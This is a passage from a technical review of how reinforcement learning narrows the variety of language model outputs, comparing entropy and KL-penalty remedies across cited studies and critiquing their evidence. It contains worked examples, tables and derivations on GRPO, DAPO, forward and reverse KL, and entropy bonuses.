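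Their figures support this conclusion for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the average distance between the final Think model's answers was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. The conclusion does not hold for the other three tasks, which are all summarisation. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose for two sets of news articles, from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. The extra variety may not be worth much, since quality also fell. A judge model preferred the Reddit summaries to reference summaries 38 per cent of the time with reasoning and 12.5 per cent without it.

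### How much of the loss is lost error?

Some of the lost variety may have been wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on only the correct answers for six tasks where correctness can be checked. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column gives the drop in variety among correct answers as a share of the drop among all answers.

| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share remaining |
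|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH (algebra) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

On HumanEval, almost all the lost variety was among failed programs. On IFEval, where a reply only has to meet formal constraints such as a word limit, nearly all the loss is narrowing among acceptable replies. Karouzos and colleagues report similar shares, except that they give 38 per cent for MBPP, apparently because they swapped the two parts. Even narrowing among correct answers does not necessarily mean that methods have disappeared, since the distances also reflect wording and layout.

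The harm is easier to see when a prompt has no single right answer. The effective number of different stories per writing prompt fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in the finished Think and Instruct models. Vocabulary became more varied, and a judge model preferred the new stories to the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons. Readers who make the same request therefore get better stories, but the stories are more alike. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested questions of value, both finished models kept only 22 per cent of the base model's diversity. The measure cannot show whether any points of view disappeared, or which ones.

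Variety also helps when a user samples several answers and takes a majority vote. A vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent and left the Think model's almost unchanged at 93. Initial accuracy alone does not explain the difference. On algebra problems, voting added 7 points for the Think model without reasoning and 15 for the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, although both scored about 49 per cent before voting.

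Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to greater variety among correct answers. This explanation is doubtful, because correct solutions to a mathematics problem all count as votes for the same answer, whichever method they use. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered but fails when the same mistake recurs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model. Variety among wrong answers is therefore useful as long as a model still makes mistakes.

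### What a fall in entropy can consist of

Yu and colleagues make a similar separation for entropy itself. Their split by the verifier's verdict R, described earlier, goes one level further if Z stands for the strategy behind a correct answer:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(R \mid x) + p_-H(Y \mid R{=}0,x) + p_+H(Z \mid R{=}1,x) + p_+H(Y \mid Z,R{=}1,x)$$

The first two terms are the same as before. The last two divide the variety among correct answers into variety of strategies and variety of wording within a strategy. The identity is exact because a complete answer determines both the verdict and the strategy.

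This form assumes that every correct answer rests on sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues' full version instead lets a share v of the correct answers rest on sound reasoning. The strategy and wording terms then cover only those answers, with weight p₊v. The full version also adds a term for uncertainty about whether a correct answer's reasoning is sound, with weight p₊, and a term for variety among correct answers with unsound reasoning, with weight p₊(1 − v).

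Suppose a policy gives 16 equally likely answers to a problem. Eight are wrong. The other eight use two sound strategies, with four wordings of each. Training could halve the number of answers in two very different ways:

| Part of the entropy (nats, rounded) | Before | Errors vanish | One strategy vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Variety among failures | 1.04 | 0 | 0.69 |
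| Variety of strategies | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Variety of wording | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| **Total** | 2.77 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Entropy falls by the same amount in the third and last columns. In the third, the policy is always right and still uses both strategies. The strategy term doubles only because correct answers are now twice as common. In the last, the policy has lost four wrong answers and one of its two strategies, and it is still wrong half the time.

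Average token entropy combines the average for correct answers and the average for wrong ones, weighted by how common each is. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong answers at all 12 endpoints they compared. The difference persisted when they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, and it was statistically clear at ten endpoints. A model's logged entropy can therefore fall just because the model makes fewer mistakes. Logged entropy can also rise while the variety of final answers shrinks, as experiments described later show.

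### Six algorithms at two sizes

To see which parts RL removes in practice, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models that had only been pretrained, on 8,000 problems with six algorithms. These were GRPO, DAPO, two other GRPO variants (EP-GRPO and GTPO), and Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates on the few tokens with the largest covariance. For 200 prompts, a judge model grouped sound solutions by core strategy, and human reviewers audited the groupings. "Strategies kept" is the effective number of strategies as a percentage of the number before RL. Accuracy and pass@64 are measured on MATH500, a benchmark of competition problems.

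| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B strategies kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 72.8% (before failure) | not reported | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
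| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Methods that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its final accuracy was within three points of GRPO's at both model sizes, 3B and 7B. At 3B, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average over five mathematics benchmarks, 27.75 per cent, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and averaged 23.35 per cent. At 7B, KL-Cov had the best average.

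Yu and colleagues conclude that entropy has no stable link with accuracy, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They ran each algorithm only once per model size, and on several of the benchmarks one more correct answer raises the score by about three points. Chance alone could change the ranking of the six algorithms, so they might have missed a moderate link. GTPO's result is more informative because its entropy was so extreme.

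GTPO's narrowing shows up when the model gets many attempts. Its pass@64 was 7 points below the untrained model's at 3B and 5 points below at 7B, and it kept the fewest strategies at both sizes. Across the algorithms, models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 among six models at 3B and 1 among five models at 7B. Yu and colleagues call this association exploratory, which is fair given so few models.

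Every trained model with a reportable result lost some variety of strategy, although the 0.1 per cent loss with EP-GRPO at 3B is too small to mean anything. The largest loss was about a sixth. However, training was mild. Yu and colleagues made one pass through the data and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Training all the weights for longer could remove more variety. Other researchers have built a benchmark for solution modes and tried replaying rare ones during training, a remedy discussed later.

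In the same runs, the covariance formula from the previous section correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7 per cent in the size of the change. The formula uses the observed changes in logits as input, so this result confirms the link between logits and entropy but does not explain why RL changes the logits as it does.

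Yu and colleagues also looked at where the entropy-lowering covariance sits. In wrong answers, the top 1 per cent of tokens accounted for 70 to 93 per cent of it, compared with 5 to 13 per cent in correct answers. (These ranges leave out GTPO, for which tied values make the top 1 per cent impossible to isolate, and the failed Clip-Cov run.)

### A run that stopped giving answers

Clip-Cov at 7B failed in a way that an entropy curve would not explain. Accuracy on MATH500 was 60.8 per cent at step 3,600, fell to 0.2 per cent by step 4,000 and stayed near zero. (The results table gives 72.8 per cent for step 3,600, and Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.) Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent.

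The verifier checks only the boxed answer, so it marks a solution without one as wrong even if the mathematics is correct. Once all eight rollouts for a prompt fail, the group provides no learning signal. Yu and colleagues found that most updates around the failure had neither a difference in reward nor any tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. The model could recover only if it happened to give a properly finished answer, which it now almost never did. The run does not show that correct strategies had disappeared, because a model can be able to solve a problem and still never finish its answer.

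### Does lost variety eventually destroy accuracy?

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that losing strategies can itself lower accuracy. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly. On AIME 2026, a set of competition problems, this eventually happened with the algorithms GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and with two versions of GRPO that penalised distance from a reference model.

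They define a strategy by how answers respond to training, without reference to their meaning. They compare whole answers i and j with the gradient product that the previous section applied to tokens:

$$K_{ij} = U_i^{\top}U_j$$

where U_i is the gradient of answer i's log-probability. Two answers belong to the same strategy if K_ij is positive (rewarding one makes the other more likely), if both respond almost equally to training on any other answer, and if they share the same set of such neighbours. In a check on correct solutions to MATH500 problems, pairs that used the same recognisable method had much higher values of K than pairs that used different methods. "Strategy capacity" is the number of strategies that remain usable, counted over all test questions.

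The theory uses two theorems to predict an accuracy cliff. The first is that RL concentrates nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100 per cent. A strategy's probability ν changes by roughly ηνf per step, where η is the learning rate and f measures how much the rewards from all training questions favour the strategy. A favoured strategy therefore gains probability in proportion to how much it already has.

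The second theorem sets a minimum capacity for a given accuracy P on N test questions. Leaving out a correction factor close to one, it is

$$|\mathcal{S}| \ \ge\ \frac{2\rho m}{(1+\rho)^2}\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

Here m is the smallest number of strategies that any question has before RL, and ρ is the lowest initial probability of any strategy. γ is an upper bound on how often a strategy for one question produces the correct answer to another. Huang and colleagues reason that RL keeps reducing capacity until it drops below this minimum, and then accuracy has to fall.

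The theorems need strong assumptions. The first applies to plain gradient descent with fresh rollouts at every step, and to answer lengths L where L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³. Gradients for single tokens must stay within fixed bounds and not cancel out over an answer. The proof also assumes that no two strategies for a question have the same average advantage. Two strategies that always succeed violate this because they earn the same reward. The second theorem requires γ to be small, which rules out multiple-choice tests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this for GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where a model can settle on one strategy without losing accuracy.

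A more serious problem is that the two proofs are inconsistent about how fast the policy changes. In the first, the probabilities of strategies shift at a rate of order ηL² per step. In the second, the whole policy changes at a rate of order η per step. With a learning rate of one in a million and 1,000-token answers, and ignoring constants, the first rate lets a strategy take over in about one step. At the second rate, the policy changes by about 0.1 per cent in 1,000 steps. The two proofs cannot both describe the same run, but the predicted cliff depends on combining them.

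The minimum is also easy to satisfy. With 500 questions, four strategies per question at 25 per cent each and γ close to zero, an accuracy of 80 per cent requires a capacity of about 185. A model with only one strategy left for each question still has a capacity of 500. The theorems are therefore weak evidence that lost variety causes the drop.

The warning metric does not depend on the cliff argument. Huang and colleagues call it the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI) and compute it from a group of G rollouts:

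$$\mathrm{MEI} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i \right\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

The vector v_i is the gradient of rollout i's log-probability with respect to the logits, which takes much less memory to store than a gradient for all the weights. The index is about 1 when the vectors are unrelated and equals G, which was 16 in these experiments, when they are identical. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for two models before RL. In their example GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early in training, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. An alarm that early shows that a run has left its starting state, but it doesn't show when accuracy will drop.

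The best evidence that strategies matter comes from an intervention called Mesh Learning. Huang and colleagues prompted the model with four different solution methods for each training problem and added a penalty when some methods gained probability faster than others. Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model that reasons before answering, scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2026 with Mesh Learning and 43.3 per cent with GRPO, a difference of about four of the 30 problems. GRPO with the same four prompts but no balancing penalty also scored 43.3 per cent, so exposure to more methods was not enough. With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's advantage over the best alternative grew to 32.6 points, which is too large to attribute to luck on a few problems.

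Huang and colleagues also found that distinct strategies became increasingly hard to elicit with prompts as training went on. These strategies may be gone from the weights, or the model may still be able to carry them out but never start them. A study of Countdown, a number puzzle, discussed later, distinguishes between these possibilities.

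## What does a KL penalty preserve, and what does it cost?

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its reference model. The reference model has the variety that RL tends to remove, so staying close to it ought to preserve that variety. How well this works depends on the size and direction of the penalty, and on how varied the reference model is.

### The optimum

For a single prompt, with reward R(y) for answer y and a penalty of strength β, the objective is

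$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the best policy, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(R/β) and normalising:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

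The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that without a penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answers. If several answers tie, any split of the probability among them is equally good.

The normalising constant cancels when we compare two answers:

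$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original probability ratio. In the earlier three-answer example, the correct answers A and B started at 60 and 10 per cent, and the wrong answer C started at 30 per cent. Plain policy gradient widened the gap between A and B. With β at 0.1, the optimum gives A 85.7 per cent, B 14.3 per cent and C 0.002 per cent, so A is still six times as likely as B. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.41 nats only because the wrong answer has lost almost all its probability.

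The penalty also preserves imbalances. If the reference model favours one correct method over another by 99 to 1, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. This is one of the main points of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). It matters in practice because Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised finetuning has often narrowed a model's range of outputs before RL begins. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which gives rare good answers a bonus that cancels the imbalance. In the 99-to-1 case with β at 0.1, the bonus would be 0.1 × log 99, or 0.46.

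With a weak KL penalty, a small difference in reward can greatly change the relative probability of two answers. If β is 0.001 and one answer scores just 0.01 more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, about 22,000. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 gives every correct answer the same score, but a reward model rarely scores two answers exactly the same. Small and possibly meaningless differences in score can therefore determine which answers the model still produces.

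Finally, an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so this doesn't rule out any answer a language model could write.

### From one in a million to almost certain

Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour once in a million answers. The behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability at the optimum |
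|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | about 1 million | about 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 can make a rare behaviour nearly certain. If the reference model shows the behaviour once in a million samples, a policy that always shows it would have a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the reference model. The KL penalty would be 1.38 at β = 0.1, which is more than the reward for the behaviour, but 0.69 at β = 0.05, which is less.

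RL that "only reweights" what a model could already do may therefore transform how the model behaves. But the formula gives the optimal policy, which training may never reach. With eight rollouts per prompt, a behaviour this rare appears about once in 125,000 prompts, and until then the rewards provide no learning signal. The penalty doesn't change the policy either, because the policy still matches the reference model, so the run can stay where it started even though a far better policy exists.

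### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty above uses reverse KL, D(π‖π_ref), which averages over the policy's answers. Forward KL, D(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's answers. Suppose the reference model solves quadratic equations by factoring half the time and by the formula half the time, and the policy's use of factoring gradually falls to zero.

| Policy's probability of factoring | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
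|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |

Reverse KL mainly discourages new behaviour, while forward KL mainly discourages forgetting. However rare factoring becomes, reverse KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but forward KL keeps growing. If a policy instead devotes half its answers to something the reference model does once in a million times, and otherwise behaves as before, reverse KL is 6.2 nats and forward KL is only 0.69.

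They also differ in how strongly they revive a behaviour that has almost vanished. If each option has its own logit, one step of gradient descent on the penalty changes the logit of option a in proportion to

$$\text{reverse: } \beta\,\pi(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right] \qquad \text{forward: } \beta\left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)-\pi(a)\right]$$

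The reverse version contains the factor π(a), so it shrinks as the behaviour becomes less likely. In the last row of the table, forward KL pushes factoring back up about 36,000 times as hard as reverse KL does.

The usual summary is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this intuition, which comes from fitting a model to a fixed target, does not carry over directly to RL with a penalty. Replacing reverse with forward KL in the objective changes the target itself. Setting the derivative to zero gives

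$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)}$$

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers still keep their original ratio, so forward KL does not correct an imbalance either. What changes is the fate of lower-scoring answers. In the one-in-a-million example with β at 0.05, the forward optimum leaves them 5 per cent of the probability and the reverse optimum leaves them 0.2 per cent. At β = 0.001, even forward KL leaves them only 0.1 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards usually matter more than the direction.

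*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) nevertheless attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL. RL with a reverse-KL penalty minimises D(π‖π\*), which is mode-seeking, so the policy may settle on one part of the target π\*. Minimising D(π\*‖π) would make the policy cover the whole target, but it requires samples from π\*, which are unavailable, so the paper approximates this objective within each group of rollouts.

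The two views can be reconciled, because mode-seeking matters only when the policy cannot match the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case. A narrow policy scores higher on the objective than a varied one if its advantage in accuracy, divided by β, exceeds its extra KL divergence from the reference model. For example, if a varied policy is right 95 per cent of the time with a divergence of 0.5 nats, and a narrow one is right 99 per cent of the time with a divergence of 3 nats, the narrow policy scores higher when β is below 0.016. A perfect policy would be both varied and always right, but if the network cannot represent one, a weak penalty favours the narrow policy.

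### Forward KL as rehearsal

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used forward KL to keep training a model on problems it could already solve. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each problem and set aside the problems with at least six correct answers for Llama models, or seven for Qwen models. They ran RL with no penalty on the remaining problems. On the problems they had set aside, they used no reward, only a divergence from the starting model, computed on correct answers that the starting model had written. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on those answers. A second version used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

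They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using problems from the BIRD benchmark. They then tested it on BIRD, on a second query benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics, which was not part of the training. The mathematics column averages six tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
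|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| DAPO with reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Rehearsal, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Rehearsal, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Reverse KL improved pass@16 on both query benchmarks without reducing single-answer accuracy on BIRD, where it did as well as forward KL. But the rehearsal methods lost much less than reverse KL on Spider and in mathematics. None of the trained models in the table matched the untrained model's pass@16 on either query benchmark.

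Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the direction of the divergence, but their two runs also differed in where they applied the reward and the penalty. The reverse-KL run applied both to every problem, whereas the forward-KL run took solved problems out of RL and replayed stored answers to them. A run that replayed the same problems with reverse KL would have separated the effect of direction from the effect of these other changes.

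Their tests of α-divergences come close. This family ranges from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, and these runs also used rehearsal. On Spider, pass@16 rose from 80.1 per cent at α = 0.2 to 83.6 per cent at α = 0.8 and 85.7 per cent with forward KL, which suggests that direction matters there. But the mathematics score was already 57.9 per cent at α = 0.2, compared with 48.5 per cent for the ordinary reverse-KL run, so most of the protection against forgetting mathematics probably came from rehearsal.

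More rehearsal preserves more of the model's abilities but can make single answers less accurate. When Li and colleagues applied both RL and JS divergence to every problem, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6 per cent, above the untrained model's, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4 per cent, slightly below GRPO's.

Li and colleagues also built a model that wrote queries in five different styles. After GRPO with reverse KL, most of the 32 samples for each question used a single style, while forward KL preserved several. The reverse-KL optimum does not by itself predict this result, since correct queries in different styles earn the same reward. The training dynamics could explain it. Another possible explanation is that the policy can change how often it uses each style but not how often each style succeeds, so a style's success rate acts as its reward. With β at 0.01, the value they used for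 reverse KL, a difference of five percentage points in success rate would then multiply the odds of choosing the better style over the other by 148.

### Evidence against forward KL

When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, forward KL did not improve average accuracy per sample over plain GRPO. Both scored 41.4 per cent, and reverse KL scored 40.6. Forward KL's benefit appeared only over many attempts, where it averaged 70.4 per cent, compared with 67.7 for GRPO and 68.0 for reverse KL. A developer who needs only one answer per problem would have little reason to switch from GRPO to forward KL.

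Huang and colleagues tested JS divergence as an ordinary penalty, with mixed results. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 6.4 per cent with JS and 13.3 per cent with either reverse KL or no penalty. With Qwen3-4B, it was 43.3 per cent with JS and 40.0 per cent with either alternative. The test has only 30 problems, so neither difference is strong evidence, but the results don't suggest that a more mass-covering penalty reliably helps in mathematics.

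There is also an argument, which Lambert discusses in connection with forgetting, that reverse KL protects prior knowledge better than forward KL does. A model might have one mode for old tasks and another for a new task. Supervised finetuning on new data minimises forward KL from those data to the model, so the model must cover the new examples and may take probability from the old mode to do so. RL learns from the policy's own answers, so it can adjust the new mode and leave the old one largely alone.

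This is consistent with the case for rehearsal, because "forward KL" refers to different distributions in the two cases. Forward KL protects whatever is in the samples, which come from new data in supervised finetuning and from the old model in Li and colleagues' method. Still, the argument does not explain what Li and colleagues observed in mathematics, where adding reverse KL to DAPO made forgetting worse.

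### How GRPO computes the penalty

Many implementations of GRPO do not optimise the objective at the start of this section. For each sampled token, they compute u, the token's reference probability divided by its current probability, and add a penalty of u − log u − 1. Over tokens sampled from the current policy, this averages to the reverse KL divergence. However, training uses its gradient, which is

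$$(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

This is the gradient of *forward* KL when averaged over the policy's tokens in a given context. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports this reversal and finds that other common implementations also fail to compute the intended gradient. Li and colleagues' reverse-KL runs used the standard GRPO implementation, which makes their comparison even harder to interpret.

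The reversal does not give GRPO the benefits of rehearsal. If a token's probability has dropped from 0.1 to one in a million, the average gradient depends on a huge correction that occurs only when the policy samples that token, which it doesn't do in most batches. Rehearsal avoids this problem because answers stored from the old model still contain the token about as often as before.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify another error, which is that GRPO doesn't reweight the penalty to account for the change in policy when it reuses rollouts from an older policy. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, add that even with fresh rollouts the penalty treats each token in isolation. An early token also determines which contexts come later, so its penalty should include part of the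 divergence that follows. Correcting this improved pass@16 in their main large-model experiment and kept entropy higher than the usual penalty did.

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation also weakens the penalty. Yao and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p for each prompt, where p is the probability of success. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is always at least 2. Without the division, the function is p, whose slope is 1. In the one-in-a-million example with β at 0.1, the reward's slope now exceeds the penalty's at every p above the starting value, so the optimal success probability is 100 per cent instead of 2.2 per cent. The same β can therefore have very different effects in different algorithms.

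### Why many recipes leave it out

Cui and colleagues tested whether a penalty on divergence from the reference model would stop entropy collapse. It kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy on held-out problems. Their alternative, KL-Cov, penalises only a small share of tokens. They note that most recent training recipes omit the usual penalty, and DAPO omits it too. Omitting it also saves computation, because the usual penalty requires running the reference model on every rollout.

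The loss of accuracy is unsurprising if the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to a weak model. In Li and colleagues' runs, reverse KL with a strength above 0.02 left the model no better than DAPO at its training task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and experiments on planning. Variety declined continuously without a penalty, while adding one preserved some variety but made the model less accurate on the training data. The paper suggests that this explains the conflicting results in the literature, because a penalty helps when the base model is capable but holds back learning when the base model is weak.

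A KL penalty does not always help, even when the base model is capable. In an ablation by Yue and colleagues, adding one left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Faulty gradients might explain some results like this, but nobody has shown that they do.

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, as in ProRL, a long training run described later. Each replacement allows another factor of exp(R/β). In the one-in-a-million example with β at 0.1, the first optimum is 2.2 per cent. If the policy reaches it and becomes the new reference, the next optimum is 99.8 per cent, the same as with a single reference and β at 0.05. With resets, the penalty therefore limits change per stage rather than total change, and it no longer protects whatever the policy lost before the latest reset.

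### Does it prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. This is correct, but that probability can be as small as one in a billion. Huang and colleagues prove that if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all probability on that strategy. Both results follow from the same formula, but the second is more relevant in practice.

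Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the penalty merely opposes a pressure that comes from maximising expected reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages A, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j$$

This is why A gained on B in the earlier example. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is too strong, because the pressure disappears once every outcome the policy still produces earns the same reward. A reverse-KL penalty also adds a term of its own:

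$$-\beta\left[p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}} - D\right) - p_j\left(\log\frac{p_j}{\pi_{\text{ref},j}} - D\right)\right]$$

where D is the current KL divergence from the reference model. The three-answer example gives an idea of which force is stronger. The table shows how fast the reward drives the two correct answers, A and B, apart, and how fast an exactly computed penalty pulls them back together.

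| Policy (A / B / C) | Reward drives apart | Penalty pulls back, β = 0.1 | Penalty pulls back, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 10% / 30% (reference) | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 95% / 4.9% / 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.0115 | 0.0011 |
| 99.9% / 0.0001% / 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 |

While the policy is still learning to avoid C, the reward has a stronger effect than the penalty at both values of β. Once C has nearly gone, the penalty has the stronger effect and can restore B if B is still reasonably common. In the last row, the policy is further from the reference model than in the row above, but the penalty's pull is about 18 times weaker because B has almost no probability left.

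## Do entropy bonuses and other remedies keep exploration alive?

A KL penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference model has. An entropy bonus needs no reference model. It adds the policy's entropy to the objective, multiplied by a coefficient α:

$$J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \alpha H(\pi)$$

RL researchers have used entropy bonuses since the early 1990s. The entropy of a distribution over N possible answers is log N minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is a reverse-KL penalty whose reference model gives every answer equal probability.

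### Why one coefficient is hard to set

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty also applies here. If one in a million possible answers is correct, halving α can again take the optimal policy from rarely right to almost always right. Wrong answers keep some probability at every positive α, though it soon becomes negligible as α falls. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, slightly overstate this when they say that the optimum gives wrong answers no probability below some value of α.

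The number of possible wrong answers grows exponentially with length, so a bonus on sequence entropy would need a smaller coefficient for longer answers. A bonus on average token entropy avoids this, but it still pulls the model towards picking tokens at random, which makes nonsense more likely as well as sensible alternatives. If the chance of a nonsense token at each position rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the share of 1,000-token answers with no nonsense tokens falls from 90 to 37 per cent.

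Cui and colleagues tested four entropy-bonus coefficients. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 stabilised entropy, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. Lochab and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.005 on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Average pass@64 on four mathematics benchmarks was 81.9 per cent without the bonus and ranged from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent with it, with no consistent trend as the coefficient increased.

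The right coefficient for the bonus also changes during training. Lochab and colleagues point out that when all rollouts for a prompt are correct, every advantage is zero and only the bonus still changes the policy. A bonus with a fixed coefficient therefore has more influence as the model solves more prompts. If the coefficient is too small and the policy collapses early, the bonus cannot easily reverse the collapse, because its effect on a rare token shrinks with the token's probability. The same is true of any reverse-KL penalty.

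Computing the bonus also takes a lot of memory. At each position, the policy gradient uses only the sampled token's probability, but exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For a 32,000-token rollout and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 4.8 billion numbers, or about 19 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Petrenko and colleagues had to move their entropy-bonus runs with a 32-billion-parameter model to larger GPUs.

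### Restraining a few tokens

DAPO's clip-higher raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more, but it does not set a target entropy. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's probability ratio stays within the clipping limits, entropy can rise by at most 28 per cent per batch. That would still allow a twelvefold increase over ten batches. In Cui and colleagues' runs, clip-higher raised entropy and improved accuracy at first, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined.

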